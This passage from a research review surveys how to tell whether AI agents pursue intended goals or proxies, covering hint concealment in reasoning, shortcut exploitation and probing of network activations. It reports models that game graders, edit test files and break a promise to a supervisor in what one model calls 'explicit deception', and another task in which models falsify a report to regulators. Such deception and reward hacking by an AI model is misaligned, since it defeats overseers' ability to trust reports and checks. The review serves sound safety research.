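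How often a model follows hints does not predict how often it conceals them. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but concealed them at a middling rate, while GPT-5.5 concealed hints most often but followed them only moderately often. Training can also move the two rates in opposite directions. Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo-3 at successive stages of its training. After training on written examples, it followed hints most often but concealed them least, sometimes working out the correct answer and then stating that it would follow the hint instead. After further training on preferences between responses, it followed fewer hints but concealed more of them, often arguing for the suggested answer and presenting it as its own conclusion.

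In most of these experiments the hint is part of the question, whereas CausalGame's leak came from software the agent was using. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models identically worded information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. When a model tailored its answer to the preference, its reasoning was less likely to mention this if the information had come from the tool. This was true of every model, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. The result is a reason to distrust counts of leak use that rely on what agents report, although adapting to a user is not the same as exploiting a leaked answer.

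### Using a leak, lacking an ability or having another goal

An agent that uses a leak may still be able to do the task without it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would use such leaks by planting optional shortcuts in data. In one task, an agent had to predict a number for each row of a table. Each row came from a source, such as a user or a device, and each source shifted its numbers by a fixed amount that could not be predicted from the other columns. The public test contained the same sources as the training data, so an agent could do well by looking up each source's earlier numbers. It could also learn how the other columns related to the number, and only this helped on a hidden test with new sources.

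Across three tasks and seven agents, 57.1% of judgements classified the final solution as exploiting a shortcut. In the table task, the share was 82.5%. These figures are good evidence that the agents used the leaks, but not that they were unable to find the genuine relation. Checking that would require a test with the leaks removed.

Even then, an agent may fail because it doesn't think of the right approach. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent called Sol had to get lamps made in a simulation, and it averaged 1.0 per trial. When the researchers told it where to buy parts, who could wire them and which stands worked well, its average rose to 9.2. It could evidently carry out most of the steps but had not found the plan by itself. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) also uses hints to separate agents that can't do something from those that don't think to. It adds a paragraph to a scientific task, with advice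 that ranges from general good practice to a specific successful strategy.

A different goal is harder to establish than either of these. Yang and colleagues' agents searched when they saw a cue, but they usually went on to solve the problem, so "search whenever the label appears" describes a habit better than a goal. Agents in BaitBench were instructed to improve their score on the public test, so an agent that looked up earlier numbers was following its instructions, even if the researchers wanted a model that would work on new data.

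Prasad and colleagues therefore added a rule warning against this kind of shortcut to half of the runs. If the agents had merely misunderstood what the researchers wanted, the rule should have greatly reduced exploitation, but the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, which went from 62.2% to 37.8%. In runs that both judges classified as exploitation, six of the seven agents nearly always showed that they recognised the shortcut or doubted the method.

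This is better evidence that the public score influenced many agents more than the rule did. But the instructions still asked for a high public score, so the agents faced conflicting requests. The same agent also used the shortcut on some tasks but not on others with the same structure.

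## Models that act on what they think the grader wants

The agents in BaitBench were told to get a high score, but a model can also pursue a score without being told to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray metadata indicating that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

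A grader is whatever scores or checks a model's output, such as a program that assigns rewards in training, a scorer in a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards would change its behaviour.

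A model can earn a lot of reward without meeting this definition. The agent that ran to the end of the level earned nearly all the reward available in training, but nothing suggests that it had any notion of a grader. The definition also doesn't specify why a model would want to please its grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or because a model that displeases its grader is likely to be modified.

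### Why editing the prompt is an unreliable test

A tester could state in the prompt what the grader rewards, then change the statement and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives two reasons to distrust the result. The statements are false and often implausible, so a model may not believe them. A capable model may also recognise the statement as a test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants to see.

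In one of the paper's examples, a model sided with the users against the grader because it reasoned that graders would reward this. It therefore passed the test by using the kind of reasoning the test was supposed to detect. Another model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. The models that pay most attention to graders may therefore look best on this kind of test.

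Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to tell whether it is acting to satisfy a grader. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of an OpenAI model reasoned about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least some transcripts, the model took such actions without mentioning the grader.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

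Højmark and colleagues instead change what the model believes before the test begins, much as Hubinger proposed altering the reward an agent sees. They train it further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that present a false claim as fact. The documents aren't in the prompt during the test, so the model has to recall the claim as it recalls other things it learned in training. The documents describe only what somebody prefers or rewards. If they also described AI models acting on those preferences, the model could imitate the descriptions, and its behaviour would reveal little about its aims.

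Early attempts failed when they taught each model the preferences of only one authority. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European Union law favored a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that wants to help its users might learn that the grader rewards a style and infer that users like it too. The researchers call this kind of inference belief transfer.

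Their solution was to describe a disagreement. A Python programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer for-loop, and in many cases either will do. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops. A second copy learns the opposite. If $f$ is the use of comprehensions, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority, the grader gap is

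$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The first term is how often the first copy uses comprehensions, and the second term is how often the second copy does. The table applies the formula to three invented models.

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader favours them | Comprehensions when users favour them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
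| Follows the users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Follows its own habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Subtracting the two copies' rates controls for salience, the possibility that reading a lot about comprehensions makes a model use them more. Both copies read equal amounts about both styles and both authorities, about 4,600 documents for each side, so salience should raise both rates equally and cancel out. The disagreement between the authorities controls for belief transfer, because a model that wants to please users has learned that users prefer the other style. A gap of zero is harder to interpret because the model may follow neither authority, give them equal weight, or not think of the documents while writing code.

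Percentage gaps also shrink when a model almost always or almost never uses a style, because the rate is already near 100% or 0% and can't go much further. The researchers therefore use the difference in log-odds when they average over several styles, where a rate $p$ becomes $\ln(p/(1-p))$. For the first invented model, the gap is $\ln 9 - \ln(1/9) \approx 4.4$.

### More training, more attention to the grader

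The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

The researchers used three choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program recovers from errors or stops at once. They also used four authorities: the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The law was a control, because EU law is not particularly relevant to writing Python. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions, and tested them on 14 coding tasks.

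For every pair that included the grader, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gap changed comparatively little for the other pairs, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The growth was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on a set of longer programming exercises.

Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the researchers ran a second experiment about honesty. The model has to finish a programming job that requires a restricted tool. To get the access rights it needs, it must promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It can then finish the job only by breaking its promise. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.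 The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after learning about a ruthless grader, so that knowledge did not corrupt an honest model. The large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The 9% shows that the same checkpoint could keep a promise when it believed promises counted, so inability does not explain the 87%.

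In a transcript the researchers selected as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. But it then reasoned that its responses usually earn credit when the tests pass, called its own plan "explicit deception", and used the tool.

The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second honesty task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to regulators. Some of the dishonesty may reflect what training rewarded, as with the kangaroo that punched monkeys. But a fixed habit of finishing tasks by any means would not have produced such different behaviour in two copies that differed only in their beliefs about the grader and the leadership.

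### Checking the measure on models with known aims

Nobody has independently established how reward-seeking the o3 checkpoints are, so Højmark and colleagues also tested models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to side with its assigned authority in situations where the grader, users and leadership disagreed, and kept the examples in which it did. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that authority were its own aim, and trained it on the result.

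On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users on comprehensions was 81 points. On the other three coding tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model, not the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. Compared with the original, the model had moved towards users, as it should have. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the method is more trustworthy for detecting a change in a model than for deciding which authority the model puts first.

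A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to earn reward by editing the files that tested their code. On comprehensions, the average grader gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalised the training more than Kimi had.

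The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of cheating that way would not explain why the models changed their coding style to suit the grader. The training seems to have taught at least gpt-oss-120b something more general about pleasing graders.

### How secure the o3 result is

Later checkpoints might just be better at absorbing the documents, or might reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. The flat results for pairs without the grader don't exclude this, because better recall would magnify a slight existing preference for the grader but leave a gap near zero unchanged. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* examines these explanations and others, and concludes that none adequately accounts for the rise.

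Chance differences between training runs are a smaller worry. The researchers trained most models only once per setting, but they repeated one setting five times with different samples of documents, and the final rates fell within 4 points of one another. The samples shared more than 80% of their documents, so the real variation is probably larger, but it would have to be many times larger to produce a gap of 78 points.

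The documents about one authority might also be more believable than those about another. That could distort the size of a gap at any one checkpoint, but it is a poor explanation for why the gap grew, because every checkpoint learned from the same documents. Side effects of the extra training are harder to rule out. The researchers measured copies of the model altered by that training but drew conclusions about the original, and they did not broadly compare the two on unrelated tasks.

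The main uncertainty is whether the result holds for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the documents may not have influenced Olmo as they did o3. Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment to make the method work, so they warn that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous. For now, the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary reinforcement learning comes from one run of one model family.

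Most of the tasks were short, and models recalled the documents less reliably in complex tasks, where a wrong goal would do the most damage. A more capable model might notice that somebody had tampered with its beliefs and hide its preferences. An authority the researchers left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence behaviour more than the grader does.

The method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect some other aim. A follow-up could vary whether the model believes the grader has any power over what happens to it later. A model protecting another aim should stop trying to please a grader it believes has no such power, while the behavior of a model that values approval for its own sake should change little.

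### What varied training does to reward-seeking

Varying the training environment worked well against simpler proxies, but it is less clear that it would work here. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a model's traits more or less common. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward, so it could make the problem worse.

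A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), shows how such an analysis can work. It borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. Let $z$ be how strongly a response shows the trait, and let $w$ be the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that response. The average level of the trait then changes by

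$$\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

The first term is selection, which is positive when training strengthens responses that show the trait more than responses that don't. The second is transmission, which measures changes in how strongly the same response shows the trait. If the trait is something in the text itself, such as a remark about the grader, the same text always shows it to the same degree, so the second term is zero. Suppose 1% of responses contain such a remark and a training step makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. The covariance in the first term is then 0.005, and the share rises from 1% to 1.5%. This can happen even if the remark doesn't cause the reward, as long as it occurs in responses that get more reward.

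An invented example shows why variety in training environments could matter. A model trains for 1,000 steps, divided equally among some number of environments. Each environment has a local trick that earns reward only there, while reward-seeking, or working out what the grader wants, earns reward in all of them. A strategy's weight in the model's choices doubles with every 50 steps in which it earns reward. Reward-seeking starts with a thousandth of the weight of each local trick.

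| Environments | Doublings of each local trick | Doublings of reward-seeking | Final weight of reward-seeking compared with a local trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | about 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | about 260 |

With one environment, both strategies grow equally and reward-seeking stays rare. When the 1,000 training steps are split across ten environments, each local trick gets only 100 steps of practice, while reward-seeking gets all 1,000. *Physics of RL* uses a more careful toy model and similarly finds that, even if reward-seeking starts out less likely, enough extra variety lets it dominate by the end of training. This follows roughly a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

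My example favours reward-seeking by assuming that it transfers perfectly from one environment to the next. It also leaves out an important competing strategy, trying to do what the user or developer wants, which is just as general and would get just as much practice. Varied training therefore favours general strategies over local tricks, but does not by itself favour reward-seeking over the intended goal. Reward-seeking gains that advantage only from environments where the grader rewards something other than what the designer intended. The o3 results are consistent with the prediction but do not test it, because they compare more training with less, rather than varied training with narrow training.

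Random coin placement helped in CoinRun because agents that simply ran to the end then sometimes lost reward. No similar change to the environment puts a reward-seeking model at a disadvantage if it correctly guesses what the grader rewards. Such a model and a well-intentioned one both earn full reward when the grader is accurate, but the reward-seeking model earns more when the grader is wrong. A designer who adds environments to eliminate simpler proxies may also add imperfect graders, and training on each one favors the model that follows the grader. Minimax-regret training has the same limitation because it also relies on a correct reward.

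Designers can reduce the conflict by making graders more accurate. They can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that they want the rewarded behaviour, so that it does not learn to disregard their wishes when it earns the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new settings.

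Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several simple motivations that all lead to behaviour that training reinforces, and that it has no special advantage over the others. A model with one of the other motivations might show only a small grader gap, because the method changes only the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards, not its other beliefs about its training.

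## Looking for the goal inside the network

A tester can also look for an agent's goal in its activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. In the four-room example, a tester might hope to find the arrow's direction in policy A's activations and the object's location in policy B's. But either network's activations could contain both, even if the network uses only one.

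### What a probe measures

The usual tool is a linear probe. The tester runs the agent many times, records its activations $g$, and labels each recording with the quantity of interest, such as which room contains the object. The probe then learns a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$ and gives that answer the score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g.$$

It predicts the answer with the highest score. Only the probe learns, while the network stays as it was.

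A probe can read a quantity that the network never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network receives $i$, $j$ and $k$ and computes $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. It outputs $i+j+k$ and multiplies the other two values by zero. A probe can read $i+j$ perfectly, but changing that value would not affect the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that larger networks can also carry unused information left over from earlier processing.

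Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count the objects in a picture. Replacing certain activations changed the networks' count, even though probes could decode little information about the count from those activations.

Some of a probe's accuracy may also come from the probe itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews evidence that probes can decode a good deal even from random features and can memorise their training examples. Hewitt and Liang check for this by giving every word a random label and training a second probe to predict those labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case in which a probe for a real property of words was 97.5% accurate, but a probe for random labels was nearly as accurate, at 91.9%.

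To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, the tester has to change the activations and watch what the agent does.

### A plan that researchers could edit

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. They trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These did far better than probes trained on the board, so the network had computed information about the agent's future moves that a linear probe could not get from the input.

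The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To redirect the agent, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. Depending on which layer they edited, the agent walked the long route in 90–99% of levels and pushed a box along it in 56–81%. With random edits of similar size, the figures were 28–34% and 4–32%.

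This is strong evidence that the agent acts on an internal plan, but it doesn't show what the agent's goal is. An edit counted as successful only if the agent still solved the level, so every successful edit ended with the boxes on the targets. The levels also contained no proxy that could have diverged from the intended goal.

### The maze network's cheese channels

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that did have a proxy, one of Langosco and colleagues' mice. It was trained with the cheese always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. In about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the mouse reached the cheese 71% of the time. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner or to the point where the routes split.

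A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out roughly like the maze. The researchers looked through them and found eleven that had high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected the mouse's choices, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

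A cruder edit was enough to redirect the mouse. The researchers removed the cheese and set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a chosen square. They measured the effect by the average probability of a correct step along the shortest path to that square. For a path of $t$ steps, with $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ the probability of the correct step at point $i$, this is

$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}.$$

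In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average $P$ of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. These are per-step probabilities, not the share of episodes in which the mouse arrived. At 0.7 per step, the chance of walking ten steps without a mistake is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, although a mouse that strays can still get there.

The edit worked best for squares near the route from the mouse's starting point to the top-right corner. When the researchers edited the seven most effective channels, $P$ was about 0.9 for squares on that route but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away. The edit raised $P$ at every distance, but far from the route the increase was usually too small to overcome the mouse's other tendencies. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also respond to cheese.

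### Where the cheese is, or what the mouse pursues

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. But the channels might represent only where the cheese is, since editing them has much the same effect as moving the cheese. Similarly, editing policy B's representation of the object's location would send the policy to another room without changing its goal.

A second experiment supports this reading. The researchers recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and the mouse often behaved exactly as if there were none. Adding the vector had no effect, as one would expect if the mouse could already see the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of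 its original position. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier account of the project, reports that random changes of similar size instead made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so subtracting the cheese vector did not just damage the network in a general way.

One can reply that a goal in a network is just machinery that draws the agent towards whatever place a signal marks, so changing the signal changes part of the goal. But the signal alone predicts behaviour poorly. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse still mostly went to the top right. A tester who found only the cheese channels could have concluded that the mouse pursues cheese.

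The researchers could also strengthen the pull of the corner. They took the difference in activations between a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and the same maze without one. Adding this difference made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both changes. The mouse therefore seems to have at least two tendencies whose strength depends on the maze. These don't explain all of its behavior, because in some mazes it goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. According to the earlier account, the team at first dismissed such cases as exceptions.

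*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* traces the signal to a later layer, where a high total in one channel pushes the mouse to go up. In mazes like those in training, when the total was high at the fork, the cheese was almost always up, and the mouse went up. In other mazes, the mouse still went up 95% of the time when the total was high, but the cheese was usually somewhere else. Editing this channel raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40% to 52%.

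In training, the cheese and the corner usually lie in the same direction. A probe trained on those mazes would predict "the cheese is up" from this channel with near-perfect accuracy, and "the corner is up" about as well. Probe results are therefore ambiguous in the same way as scores. If the arrow is always correct in the four-room example, training a probe on those episodes can't show whether it has found the arrow's direction or the object's location.

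### When the probe reads back the input

Craftax is a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. A researcher trained a network with about five million parameters to play it, then looked for the agent's current subgoal in its activations. Linear probes predicted the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. These probes were highly accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation.

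The agent received a symbolic description of its surroundings and inventory, which often made the next step obvious. A player with wood and coal beside a crafting table is likely to make a torch, and a probe can learn to predict that from the description alone. If a probe predicts the next step accurately from the network's activations, the network may only have passed its input along.

This baseline matters most when designers supply helpful features. Suppose the four-room agent receives the arrow as four numbers, one for each room, with a 1 for the room the arrow points to and a 0 for the others. A linear probe on those four numbers identifies the object's room every time in training. A probe on the activations of policy A, B or C could do no better, even if one of them contained a detailed representation of the object. With a camera image as input, the baseline would be much weaker, because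 a linear probe cannot easily find an object from pixels. But a probe on activations that beat this weaker baseline might show only that the network had learned to locate objects in images.

Comparing a probe with the input can also show what a network has discarded. For example, Mammadov and colleagues could not recover the target corner from their teacher's encoding.

The Craftax researcher concluded that the agent did not represent explicit goals. Matching the baseline is weak evidence for this, because a network can act on information without changing its form. The intervention provides better evidence, since adding the probes' weights to the agent's activations, as Bush and colleagues had done in Sokoban, did not make the agent pursue other goals.

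Changing the agent's parameters worked better. The researcher took copies of the agent and trained each one further with a different reward, such as a reward only for killing cows or only for making torches, while penalising large changes to the parameters. The researcher then copied the parameters that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the five million parameters was enough for the original to perform as well as the retrained copy. Transplants for two rewards usually worked when combined, and the transplants for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons shared many parameters.

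The researcher interprets the agent as having a collection of reflexes, each tied to a familiar task, which retraining can strengthen or weaken. Most of the new rewards were for things the agent already did in the normal game, and the researcher found no sign of a general planner that could be given any goal. But the experiment doesn't settle whether this interpretation is right. It shows that a small change can give the agent a new priority, but the parameters that change most in retraining may not be the ones that determined its earlier priorities.

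### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time and always saw the whole map.

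The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so it was not relying on a habit such as heading for a particular corner. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its unnecessary moves went towards it. Another grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

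The key resembles those that Langosco and colleagues' agent hoarded, but the evidence of a separate goal is weaker here. The model ignored the key in most runs without a door, and it reached the goal in 98.9% of them. A move on a grid usually brings the player closer to a given square or farther away, so about half of all aimless moves would also go towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained how to use keys and doors even when there was no door.

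The researchers trained probes to predict what was in each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A linear probe was right 39% of the time and a small neural network 70–76%. The decoded maps were blurry, but on average they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. After the model had reasoned, the maps' accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the activations by then related more to the next move.

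Arghal and colleagues used these maps to test whether the model's mistakes were reasonable given what it represented. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were optimal on the decoded one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, some moves would match by chance, and comparing them with maps decoded from unrelated grids would show how many. Across all moves, the real map fit the model's behavior better, with 87% of moves optimal on the real map and 83% on the decoded one.

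Another set of probes predicted the model's next ten moves at once. After the model had reasoned, the best probe got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1%. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because the prompt contains the whole map and a route often repeats the same move several times. A probe of the same size trained on the map itself would be a fairer comparison.

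The researchers did not find the goal in any one place in the network. They moved the goal or the model's position in the text, recorded the activations, and copied them into a run on the original grid. Copying one layer at a time changed none of 456 moves. Copying every layer at once always changed the move, but only at the words of the map or just before the answer. Copying at the map in effect gave the model a different map, and copying just before the answer probably transferred a finished decision. Neither result identifies a representation of the goal that the model forms between reading the map and choosing a move.

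### What would count as internal evidence

A convincing case for an internal goal has to meet several conditions. First, a probe should predict the goal better from the network than from the input. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) measures how much of the possible improvement over a baseline a probe achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

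The paper's baseline is always guessing the most common answer, but a probe on the raw input can replace it. If the input probe is right 90% of the time and the probe on the network is right 95% of the time, recovery is 0.5. If the input probe is always right, the denominator of recovery is zero, so the tester has to remove the hint from the input before comparing the two probes.

Second, editing the representation should change the agent's behaviour in the predicted direction, and by more than a random edit of the same size does. Third, the edit should still have this effect when the hint is absent. Otherwise the tester may have found only where the network stores the hint.

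| Agent | Better than a probe on the input? | Does editing redirect it? | Tested without a reliable hint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban player | Yes | Yes | No hint to remove |
| Maze mouse | Not compared | Partly, best near the route to the corner | Yes |
| Craftax player | No | Not by editing activations | No |
| Language model in a grid | Compared only with guessing | Only by copying every layer | No hint to remove |

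An agent could meet all three conditions and still not always pursue the goal its designer intended. Policy C looks for the object when the arrow is gone, so a tester could find the object's location in its activations, edit it, and send C to another room. With the arrow back, C would follow the arrow, and the same edit might do nothing. The tester therefore also has to make the edit while a wrong arrow is in view and see whether the agent follows the arrow or the edited location.

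## How to test whether a goal survives without the hint

Editing activations requires access to the network. Most researchers have instead changed what the agent observes and watched what it does. The table compares the main cases. "Wrong goal" means the agent competently pursued something other than the intended goal. "Lost ability" means it could no longer do the task competently, and "neither" means the result has another explanation.

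| Case | Hint | Who had it, and when | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever Hans | Questioner's head movements | The horse, always | Removal and conflict | Neither: no sign that he could do arithmetic |
| Cloned Atari players | Expert's previous action | The student, in training | Letting the policy act for itself; retraining without the hint | Lost ability |
| Robots with instructions | Familiar arrangement of objects | The policy, always | Blank and swapped instructions | Wrong goal in many episodes, lack of ability in others |
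| CoinRun | Coin always at the end | The agent, in training | Conflict | Wrong goal |
| Maze mouse | Cheese in or near one corner | The agent, in training | Conflict; edited activations | Wrong goal, though cheese still attracted it |
| Pong | Opponent's paddle | The agent, always | Removal, conflict, retraining without the hint | Unclear from scores alone |
| GoalCycle3D | Expert bot | The agent, on and off in training | Withdrawal and conflict | Probably a wrong goal |
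| Poisoned doors | Location of the prize | The teacher, in training | Letting the student act alone | Neither: missing information |
| Navigation robots | Exact position | The agent, in training | Removal; a substitute sensor | Lost ability, mostly recovered with the substitute |
| Self-distilled language models | Answer or worked solution | The teacher, in training | New problems without the reference | Neither in some models, lost ability in others |
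| Language models with tools | Cue word in the question | The agent, in training | Conflict | Neither: a habit |
| CausalGame | Name of the experiment | The agent, during the test | Removal | Neither: an inflated score |
| o3 checkpoints | What the grader rewards | The model, from documents added before the test | Changed beliefs | Wrong goal on some tasks |

The possible tests depend on who had the hint. If the agent receives it, a tester can make the hint disagree with the intended goal, and every "wrong goal" in the table comes from such a test. This test can't be used if only a teacher had the hint, because the finished student receives no hint to falsify.

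### What each test can establish

A high score on a removal test shows that the agent can do the task without the hint, but it doesn't rule out a policy like C. A low score could mean that the agent only follows the hint, that it needs the hint to find the target, or that the missing input disrupted its behavior.

Shuffling replaces the hint with its value from another episode, which keeps the input looking normal. A shuffled arrow is usually wrong, so this is mostly a conflict test. The tester should therefore analyse the episodes with a wrong arrow separately and record which room the agent entered. An agent that follows the arrow and one that picks rooms at random both succeed 25% of the time on average, but only the first always enters the room under the arrow.

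A conflict test shows which of two things an agent follows when they call for different actions. It is most convincing when the same run also shows that the agent could have done the right thing. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknown variables. The prompt told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables. When given 6 + 2, Gopher first responded with a question about the value of 6, and after the reply it correctly answered 8. The correct answer shows that Gopher could do the sum, even though it had learned to respond with a question first.

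Withdrawing the hint partway through an episode tests whether the agent has retained the information. In GoalCycle3D, this test distinguished the agent that remembered the expert's route from the one that needed the expert present. It doesn't show whether an agent would reject a bad hint.

Retraining without the hint is the only direct way to measure how well an agent could perform without it. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), an astrophysics text, distinguishes this from how much a trained model relies on an input. Retraining also has the advantage that the new model never meets an input unlike those it trained on. But *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that retraining changes the model under study. If a designer retrains policy A without the arrow and gets policy B, B's perfect score shows that the task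 can be learned without the arrow, but A still follows arrows.

Testers can extend the conflict test to information an agent holds in its parameters by changing the agent's beliefs. This takes two copies with opposite beliefs, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* shows with the early o3 checkpoint. The checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, even the set describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, probably because both sets made honesty more salient. A tester with only that copy could have concluded that the model was defying the grader.

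### An agent that wants the object but cannot find it

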